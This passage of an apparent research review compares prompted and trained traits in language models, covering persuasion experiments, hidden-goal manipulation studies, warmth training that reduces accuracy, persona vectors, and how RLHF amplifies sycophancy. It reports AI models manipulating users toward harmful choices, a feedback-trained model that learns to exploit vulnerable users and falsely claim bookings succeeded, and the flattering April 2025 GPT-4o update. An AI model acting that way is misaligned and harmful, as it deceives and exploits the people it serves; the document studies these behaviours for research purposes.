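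Fine-tuning can also have a larger effect than Hackenburg and colleagues found. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes (d = 0.30), while further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing (d = 0.03). The results may differ because the studies started from different models. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold a competent conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues measured the gain over a model that had been trained on conspiracy websites and may have argued badly.

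### Two versions of GPT-4o

One of the largest differences in the experiments came from training done by OpenAI rather than the researchers. Under the same set of prompts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training, though outsiders can't inspect what OpenAI changed.

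In a head-to-head test, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points in persuasive effect. That is more than the best prompt gained over the plain instruction, and slightly more than the 3.19 points that the researchers' trend line predicts from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. Someone who reran a published persuasion experiment on GPT-4o a few months later, with the same prompt and under the same model name, could have found an effect more than a third larger.

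Asking for facts increased the newer version's persuasiveness by more than the older one's. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the same request can even make a chatbot less persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade does. They copied the information prompt and, in two studies with 19,145 people, measured the share who took the chatbot's side on immigrants' college tuition or the minimum wage.

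| Increase in people taking the bot's side (percentage points) | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, first study | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, second study | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small relative to their uncertainty, so the losses for the two OpenAI models matter more. In the second study, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. An experimenter who tested only one prompt could have ranked it either first or last. The effect of a persuasion prompt therefore depends on which model receives it, as Conlon and Schwardmann also found for their sycophantic sentence.

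### More claims and less accuracy

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuasive prompts and persuasive training both led the models to make more factual claims. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of opinion change. Under the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

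That prompt asked for facts, so the increase is unsurprising. The reward model had no such instruction and was trained only on records of whose minds had changed, but it also selected Llama replies that contained more claims. This is some evidence that prompting and training can lead to the same kind of persuasion.

The added claims can't account for the whole effect, however. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would produce about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain, so the Llama replies must also have become more persuasive in ways other than the number of claims. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, using explicit sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the user sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 made unusually many of them under the plain prompt. Nobody randomized these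 tactics, though, so a chatbot may have called for action when a user already seemed convinced.

Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. Selecting replies lowered the share by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models, and the newer GPT-4o scored 12.5 points below the older one.

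The false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims, not what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A prompt that tells a model to lie would therefore poorly imitate a persuasive model whose errors come from making many claims.

### Every persuader had been told to persuade

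All these comparisons measure how well a model carries out an instruction. Even the bots with extra persuasion training were prompted to persuade, so the experiments show that training can improve the skill but not that it gives a model any inclination to use it. The newer GPT-4o is more persuasive than the older version when instructed to persuade. The study didn't test whether it also influences people more when they ask it a neutral question about immigration, because no group discussed the issues with either version uninstructed. Rathje and colleagues did include such a group, and they detected no change in participants' views on gun control after conversations with GPT-4o.

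A campaign or government that wanted to sway voters could write much the same prompt as these experiments use, so they directly test the persona it would deploy. They are much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary assistant might push its users towards an opinion because of its training.

### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

Some experiments on manipulation come a step closer to showing an unprompted tendency by giving the model a goal and letting it choose the methods. In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people discussed imaginary purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o. Each task had one good option and three that were harmful in some way. When the task was to choose a fitness tracker on a budget, for example, one harmful option was a cheap tracker with a costly subscription.

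A neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. A manipulative adviser had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third adviser had the same rule and a list of tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| Result (%) | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
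| Decisions that moved to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Decisions that moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| People who mentioned signs of influence, purchases | 0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |
| People who mentioned signs of influence, emotional problems | 2.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 |

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough and that tactics add little. But with about 38 people per group making three decisions each, the purchase data are compatible with anything from a reduction in harmful shifts of about 14 percentage points to an increase of about 11 when tactics are added. The list of tactics may also have made the manipulation easier to notice during purchases, although the difference between 13% and 29% could be due to chance.

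The goal-only prompt also contained more than a goal. It told GPT-4o to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, and supplied a personality profile to work from. This already gave the model much of what it would need to manipulate the user.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison. This Google DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Both versions of the chatbot had a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, put more money into a risky fund or prefer one of two food supplements. The researchers told one version to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave the other no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that also favored one side instead of talking to a chatbot.

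The table gives the percentage of each group with the stated outcome, calculated from the published counts. People who changed sides had started out opposed to the goal, while those whose view strengthened had started out neutral or in favor.

| Outcome (%) | Cards | Goal only | Goal and manipulation | Do the two bots differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 | No |
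| Policy: signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 | No |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35 | 62 | 65 | No |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 | Yes |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 | No |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 | Yes |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 | Yes |

The two bots differed significantly on three of 12 outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues stress how often they found no difference, but the bot with manipulative instructions had the higher rate on all 12, if only barely on some. That pattern is more consistent with a small advantage than with none, though the outcomes overlap in the people they cover, so they aren't 12 independent tests. The instructions clearly mattered on health, where the bot with only a goal did no better than the cards. Participants found both bots repetitive on health and less helpful than in the other two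 areas.

The instruction had a far larger effect on what Gemini wrote. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues when the prompt told Gemini to use them, compared with 8.8% when it gave only the goal. Yet people's views changed only slightly more, possibly because some tactics put people off. Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when participants were already resisting. The cue counts are also approximate, because another language model did the counting, and it matched human judgments only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult examples.

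### What the goal-only condition adds

If a prompt tells a model to use guilt, the guilt in its replies is weak evidence of the model's own habits. The 8.8% rate is stronger evidence because Gemini used those tactics without being told to, despite instructions not to deceive. Akbulut and colleagues treat this condition as a measure of the model's more intrinsic propensity to manipulate.

But the propensity depends heavily on having a goal. In conversations with simulated participants, the researchers also tested a version of Gemini that only had to help the participant reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies from the version told to manipulate, 22.3% from the version given a goal but not told to manipulate, and 1.9% from the helper. The helper comes closest to a default model, but no human participant talked to it, so its effect on people is unknown.

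The goal-only bot is therefore a good stand-in for an assistant whose operator has told it to meet a sales target or promote a political line. It is a less certain stand-in for a model that has learned manipulation from user feedback, since that model would have neither an instruction nor a stated goal. Such a model might use tactics that people enjoy, because users would give worse feedback on tactics they resent.

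### A covert goal in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had to discuss the topic the researchers had chosen. In ordinary use, a chatbot with a covert goal has to wait until a relevant topic comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, but only in passing and at most once per session. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

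Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would have shifted the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average effect on the 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest is probably because a passing remark can contain little persuasion. Secrecy wasn't the obstacle, since opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations when Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had hidden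 instructions to praise it. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

For political persuasion, then, the setting of an experiment can matter more than whether a prompt or training made the bot persuasive. A model that had acquired a political slant in training would have as few opportunities to persuade users as a prompted one. A sycophantic model probably wouldn't have this problem, because users give an assistant something to agree with in almost any conversation.

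## Warmth and personality: the same trait induced by prompt and by fine-tuning

A direct way to compare prompting with training is to give one model the same trait by each method and see what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They measured the models' answers rather than people's reactions, so their results bear on fidelity.

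### Five models trained to be warm

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, balanced across six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 replies to be warmer. Its instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to preserve every factual detail while adding reassurance, validating the user's feelings and writing as if to "a trusted friend".

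Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral Small, Qwen, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Some questions included a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Some included a personal remark, such as the user saying they felt sad.

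| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A remark deferring to the model | 5.2 |
| A remark expressing any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the unmodified questions wrong, depending on the task, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase, though smaller than the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract.

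These figures come from several statistical models and aren't exactly comparable. In the analysis behind the last row, the gap was 6.8 points on plain questions, where the user revealed no feelings and claimed nothing false. That is more than half of the 12.1-point gap. Warmth training made the models less accurate in general as well as more deferential. A researcher who used one of these models to study flattery would also expose people to mistakes unrelated to flattery.

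Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores on broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The conversations and the training procedure therefore can't explain the warm models' errors, although the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth.

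### The same instructions as a system prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the original versions of the same three models a system prompt containing the warmth instructions. Accuracy fell again, but by less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently across models and tasks. But when users stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

An experimenter who prompted one of these models to be warm would therefore usually get a more accurate chatbot than a company would get by fine-tuning it for warmth. This may not matter in a study of how much people like a warm chatbot, but a study of whether one leaves people with false beliefs would probably understate the harm if it used the prompted version.

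However, the comparison held the instructions constant but not the resulting warmth. If the prompted models were less warm than the trained ones, they might have made fewer errors for that reason alone. A stricter test would measure warmth and errors at several strengths of each method and compare the models at equal warmth.

The side effects of fine-tuning also depend on the training data. If developers fine-tune a model on answers that are unchanged except for an opening compliment, the model can learn to add the compliment and otherwise answer as before. If a prompt asks the original model for a compliment instead, the model may also change the rest of its answer to fit the praise. In that case, prompting would have worse side effects than fine-tuning.

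*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth causes these declines. It tests system prompts ranging from minimal to extreme warmth on 11 datasets, along with prompts that reserve warmth for emotional content. It also retrains three models on replies with no particular tone, with warmth throughout, or with adaptive warmth. The adaptive version matters for the comparison with deployed assistants because a company might well train its assistant to comfort a grieving user and still answer a medical question plainly.

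### Equal trait scores, unequal side effects

In another experiment, the prompt did more damage than one kind of training and less than another. Li, Liu and colleagues (*BIG5-CHAT*, 2024) built 100,000 short dialogues expressing high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism. To make the language realistic, they drew on about 850,000 Facebook posts paired with their writers' personality scores.

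They gave these traits to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by prompting, fine-tuning on the dialogues, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one reply over another without a separate reward model. All three highly neurotic versions scored 5.0 out of 5 for neuroticism on a standard questionnaire, but their reasoning scores differed widely.

| Reasoning score (%) | No personality | Prompt | Fine-tuning | DPO |
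|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 22.1 |
| Common sense | 53.7 | 49.5 | 80.1 | 46.5 |
| General reasoning | 54.0 | 43.6 | 53.5 | 32.9 |

The two trained versions learned from the same dialogues, but one kept the original model's mathematical ability and the other lost most of it. A prompted persona could therefore match one trained model closely and another with the same trait poorly. Part of the difference may come from how neurotic each version was, since 5.0 is the questionnaire's maximum score and versions that reach it can't be ranked.

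These results are weaker evidence about unprompted behavior than they seem, because Li and colleagues also named the desired trait in the trained models' instructions during testing. They therefore compared a prompt alone with a prompt plus training.

Prompts also have different side effects in different models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of 13 models, but in one other model the correlation was negative (−0.475). An experimenter who prompts for friendliness can't assume it will bring the usual amount of sycophancy.

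Training for warmth doesn't always reduce accuracy either. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to have a "loving" persona that validates feelings and offers kind support. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Ibrahim and colleagues also used, the score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% for Qwen, barely changed for Llama and rose slightly for Gemma. Qwen's score fell almost as much with a persona designed to tell hard truths, so warmth probably wasn't the cause. But this version of the test measured only which listed answer the model gave the highest probability, and it included no users stating false beliefs, so it could have missed errors that appear in conversation.

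### Telling the model to drop the trait

Participants can push back against a chatbot's manner, and if the persona gives way, the treatment changes partway through the experiment. Early evidence suggested that training makes a trait harder to reverse. In *Extroversion or Introversion?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave three small models personality traits from the Myers–Briggs system, which sorts people into types such as extrovert and introvert. They measured the traits with a 200-item questionnaire. Prompting usually shifted the scores further than fine-tuning did.

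The researchers then asked each model to adopt the opposite trait. A Qwen model did so for 87.5% of traits when the original trait came from a prompt, 50% when it came from fine-tuning, and 12.5% when it came from both. Fine-tuning thus produced a weaker but more durable personality. These models are old and small, and a model that rates itself as outgoing on a questionnaire may not write that way in conversation.

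Maiya and colleagues tested written replies instead. They gave the three models 11 personas, including a sycophantic one. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and had a larger model answer questions with those statements in its system prompt. They then trained each small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own, so the trained persona was partly a copy of a prompted one. In a second stage, they trained the small model on its own descriptions of its character and on conversations it held with itself.

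The researchers compared these models with versions that had only a system prompt or a steering vector. They asked 500 questions, each with an added instruction to break character, for example by ignoring any role-play and answering in line with "your real identity". A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked much better for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen, and training was the most reliable on average.

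The instruction partly explains this result. When told to be its real self, a prompted model can return to its default behavior, but a trained model's default is the persona. The test confirms that training changed the default, but it doesn't show that a prompted model would drop its persona when an ordinary participant objects to something it said.

Durability also depended on the kind of training, and models that had been through only the first training stage were more easily drawn back to their old manner than models that had been through both. In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply and a trained version answered the follow-up "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after the first stage alone and from 0.86 to 0.95 after both.

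Prompted personas may also be easier to notice. A language model compared pairs of replies and judged the fully trained version more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of cases for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. Maiya and colleagues suggest that Gemma exaggerated its prompted personas less. In a more extreme case, from *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to "act paranoid" inserted notes saying that it wasn't really experiencing paranoia, and often ended by recommending professional help. A version fine-tuned on paranoid behavior did neither.

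But a trained disposition can also be easy to override, as the unsteered Llama was in Kirk and colleagues' tests. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that a system prompt putting accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all of them. Companies train their assistants to follow instructions as well as to please users, so a request for accuracy can outweigh the habit of agreeing. So resistance to reversal is not a reliable sign of a trained disposition.

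As a side effect, the accuracy prompt increased failures to acknowledge users' feelings appropriately in seven of the eight models. Prompting a default model to be less sycophantic therefore also changes other behavior, which matters for experiments that use such a bot as the comparison arm.

A good reversal test needs several versions of the same model. *More Than Just Style* (2026) describes a design that tests an original model and a trained one, each with and without a personality prompt. The trained model also receives prompts that support or oppose its trained preference. Comparing the two models under the same prompt shows how much of the training's effect remains. The design measures both the size and direction of the change, because a trait can become much weaker without reversing.

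### Fading during a long conversation

A persona may fade during a conversation even if nobody objects to it. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with the personas of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations consisted of interview questions about the character, and others of ordinary requests, such as planning a trip or finding a recipe. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points, beginning before the first round.

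The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when users made ordinary requests. The models moved towards the way they behaved with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. For example, models with personas at first complied with more harmful requests than the default model did, but they refused more as the conversations went on. By the end, the replies contained 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguished the persona from the default. Larger models held their personas better, though not perfectly.

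One likely reason is that the system prompt makes up less and less of the text the model responds to. Fading can begin early. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues' live chats about personal conflicts lasted eight turns.

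If a sycophantic persona fades in this way, participants receive a mixture of the persona and the default model, and the study underestimates the effect of the full persona. Many short sessions reduce this problem compared with one long conversation, provided the bot starts each session afresh. The size of the problem for flattery is unknown. A flatterer is much closer to a default assistant than a vampire is, so a flattering persona would change less if it reverted to the default. The conversations in this experiment were also synthetic, and longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot use.

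Default models drift too. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), three models stayed close to their usual assistant persona during coding and writing conversations of up to 15 turns, but moved away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in models from several providers over coding sessions with thousands of steps. A model that would say it had no preferences in a new chat might say after a long session that it liked Python. Researchers matching a persona to a default model should therefore compare the two on the same topic and at the same point in the conversation.

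### Excluding people whose bot broke character

When a persona fails during an experiment, the researcher has to decide what to do with the participant's data. Carro excluded people whose sycophantic bot had put accuracy first, as well as people in either group who had not followed instructions. These exclusions removed 70 people, or 41% of those who took part, but Carro did not report how many belonged to each group or how many had a bot that broke character.

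Excluding people whose bot broke character can leave a more trusting group, just as removing people who notice flattery can. Suppose 100 trusting and 100 doubtful people use a sycophantic bot. If the bot stayed in character with everyone, 80% of the trusting people and 40% of the doubtful ones would follow its advice, for an average of 60%. But doubtful people question the bot more, so it breaks character with half of them and with only a tenth of the trusting people. Excluding those conversations leaves 90 trusting people, 72 of whom follow the advice, and 50 doubtful people, 20 of whom do. The average rises to about 66%, although nobody's reaction to the persona has changed.

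Excluding conversations in which the bot didn't follow the persona also changes the treatment. Carro's instructions sometimes produced an accurate bot, and default assistants are sometimes accurate too. By excluding the failures, Carro tested a more consistently flattering bot than the instructions produced.

In this case, persona failures alone could not have reversed the main behavioral result. Even if all 70 rejected people had been in the sycophantic group and had followed the bot, the share who followed it would have risen from 29 of 50 to 99 of 120, or 82.5%, still below the 94% for standard ChatGPT. The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction, and exclusions from the standard group could also have affected it.

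Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring outcomes for everyone and analyzing people in the groups they were assigned to. This estimates the effect of being given the prompted bot, including its failures. If they want the effect of a persona that holds, they can calculate

effect where the persona holds = effect of assignment / share of conversations in which it held

If assignment to the sycophantic bot lowers trust by 20 points and the persona holds in 80% of conversations, the estimated effect of the persona when it holds is 20 / 0.8, or 25 points. This assumes that people whose bot did not hold the persona reacted as they would have to the comparison bot. That is reasonable if the persona failed from the start and the comparison bot is the default version of the same model, but much less so if the bot flattered someone for five turns and then stopped.

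### What persona vectors reveal about a shared mechanism

Prompted and trained traits might resemble each other because both use the same representation inside the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors as a way to look for such a representation. A persona vector is a steering vector that researchers find by prompting a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the steps. Researchers write one prompt that asks for the trait and another that asks for its opposite, and have the model answer the same questions under each. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior. The researchers average the activations over the remaining answers and subtract:

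v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with its opposite)

Besides steering a model, the vector can measure what fine-tuning has done. Researchers record the average activations before and after training and calculate how far they moved in the direction of v:

shift along v = (activations after − activations before) · v / |v|

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. A large positive shift along the sycophancy vector suggests that training made the model more sycophantic. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors found by prompting predict, and can control, the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. This is good evidence that prompted and trained traits share something inside the model.

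Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that this common element appears long before post-training. They extracted vectors for four personas, including a sycophantic one, at 17 points while the model OLMo 3 was learning to predict text. Vectors from within the first 0.22% of this training could still steer the finished assistant. This supports Marks and colleagues' proposal that post-training selects among characters the model has already learned.

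The evidence for an identical mechanism is weaker. The earliest vectors still steered the finished model, even though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction). Successful steering with a vector therefore doesn't prove that training used that direction.

Measuring the shift along the sycophancy vector v also misses every change in other directions. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations a total distance of 10, with a shift of 6 along v. The movement perpendicular to v is then √(10² − 6²) = 8. Another model could have the same shift along v but completely different changes in the other directions, which might include the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training.

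*Personality Vector* (2025) compared the full activations of a model prompted to have a personality with those of a version fine-tuned to have it, while both answered the same questionnaire. The cosine similarity was above 0.90 at every layer. But two versions of one model reading the same questions will have similar activations whatever their personalities, so this figure would be informative only alongside the similarity between models with different personalities.

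Prompting can't reveal some traits because the model won't act them out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers can recover the direction for such a trait by transferring a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model. The original model therefore had the capacity for the behavior, even though the standard prompts couldn't bring it out. If training strengthened such a disposition, an experimenter who relied on a system prompt to reproduce it might get only refusals and disclaimers.

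## Learning from user approval: trained manipulation and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

In the experiments on warmth and personality, researchers picked a trait and trained a model to have it. Developers of commercial assistants rarely want sycophancy, but they can produce it by rewarding something else, such as users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's guidelines for the model discouraged flattery, but the updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days.

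### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

To look for the source of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to make assistants more helpful. A human rater had chosen the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and predicts the rater's choice from the total. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

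Other things being equal, raters preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. They also preferred truthful replies. No feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which seems too little to make a model sycophantic.

However, training can magnify a preference of that size. Suppose an agreeing reply beats an equally good alternative 56% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the agreeing reply higher by log(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. According to the formula for ideal RLHF, a model that agreed with 20% of users before training will agree with 24% afterwards if the penalty β is 1. If β is 0.1, the model will agree with 74%.

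### Where training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when ideal RLHF makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. If p is the share of replies that agree before training, then

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(reward / β) over the agreeing replies, m_correct is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the same as in the formula for ideal RLHF. The formula works for any feature that a reply either has or lacks. For the earlier poem example, it gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1.64) / 2.79 = 0.33, which is the rise in affirming replies from 20% to 53%.

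Under light training, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase it. When a model already corrects nearly everyone, the term p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so training has little agreement to amplify. A prompted persona may not follow this pattern, because an instruction to agree can take effect even on questions where the model would otherwise correct the user.

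Raters can prefer most agreeing replies to a correction without creating a sycophantic reward. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies each beat the correction in 55% of comparisons, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 5%. If the reward model fits these choices exactly, the average reward for agreement minus the reward for correction equals the average log-odds, 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so correction has the higher average reward.

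Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 replies endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

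They then had a model answer without those instructions and used a reward model to select the best of its replies. Selecting from more replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on questions where the reward favored correction. This helps explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. It also means that training on such a reward can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others.

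The test also used prompted replies successfully, because the replies one model wrote on instruction correctly indicated how selection would change another model's uninstructed replies.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor agreement most when they rate replies to their own messages, because they may hold the mistaken belief that a good reply would correct. They did not test this conjecture, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect come from users rating replies to their own messages.

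### A model that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on that kind of rating. They started with a small Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback.

The researchers trained the model in repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labeled good more likely and replies labeled bad less likely. Unlike standard RLHF, KTO doesn't require people to compare pairs of replies. After each round, they collected new conversations and ratings with the updated model and trained it again.

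| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step | A pleasant experience after taking it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

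These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like setting, the researchers then had only some users reward harmful replies. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

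Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often showed little change on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

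In their written reasoning, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually arrives at its reply, but a persona explicitly instructed to exploit people could well reason and write differently.

These results depend on feedback rules that the researchers wrote. They show that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority if its members reward harmful replies and reveal themselves in what they write, but not how many real users do either. Williams and colleagues call the setup for the risky first steps unrealistic, and say that repeating the training with real users would be expensive and ethically difficult.

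### Why one persona for everyone would miss this

A typical persona prompt gives every participant the same treatment. Suppose a trained model gives harmful encouragement to 90% of a vulnerable 2% of users and to nobody else, so that 1.8% of all users receive it. A persona that gave such encouragement to a random 1.8% of people would match the trained model's overall rate, but in an experiment with 1,000 participants, it would probably reach none of the 20 vulnerable ones. A persona that gave it to everyone would reach all 20, but the average result would mostly reflect the other 980, who would not have received it from the trained model.

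An experimenter could instead prompt a model to target certain people, but would first need to know whom the trained model targets and how it recognizes them. The trained model learns this from the feedback.

Some vulnerable groups are also too small for ordinary experiments to sample reliably. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 users would include fewer than one such person on average.

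### What OpenAI changed, and why its tests looked good

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

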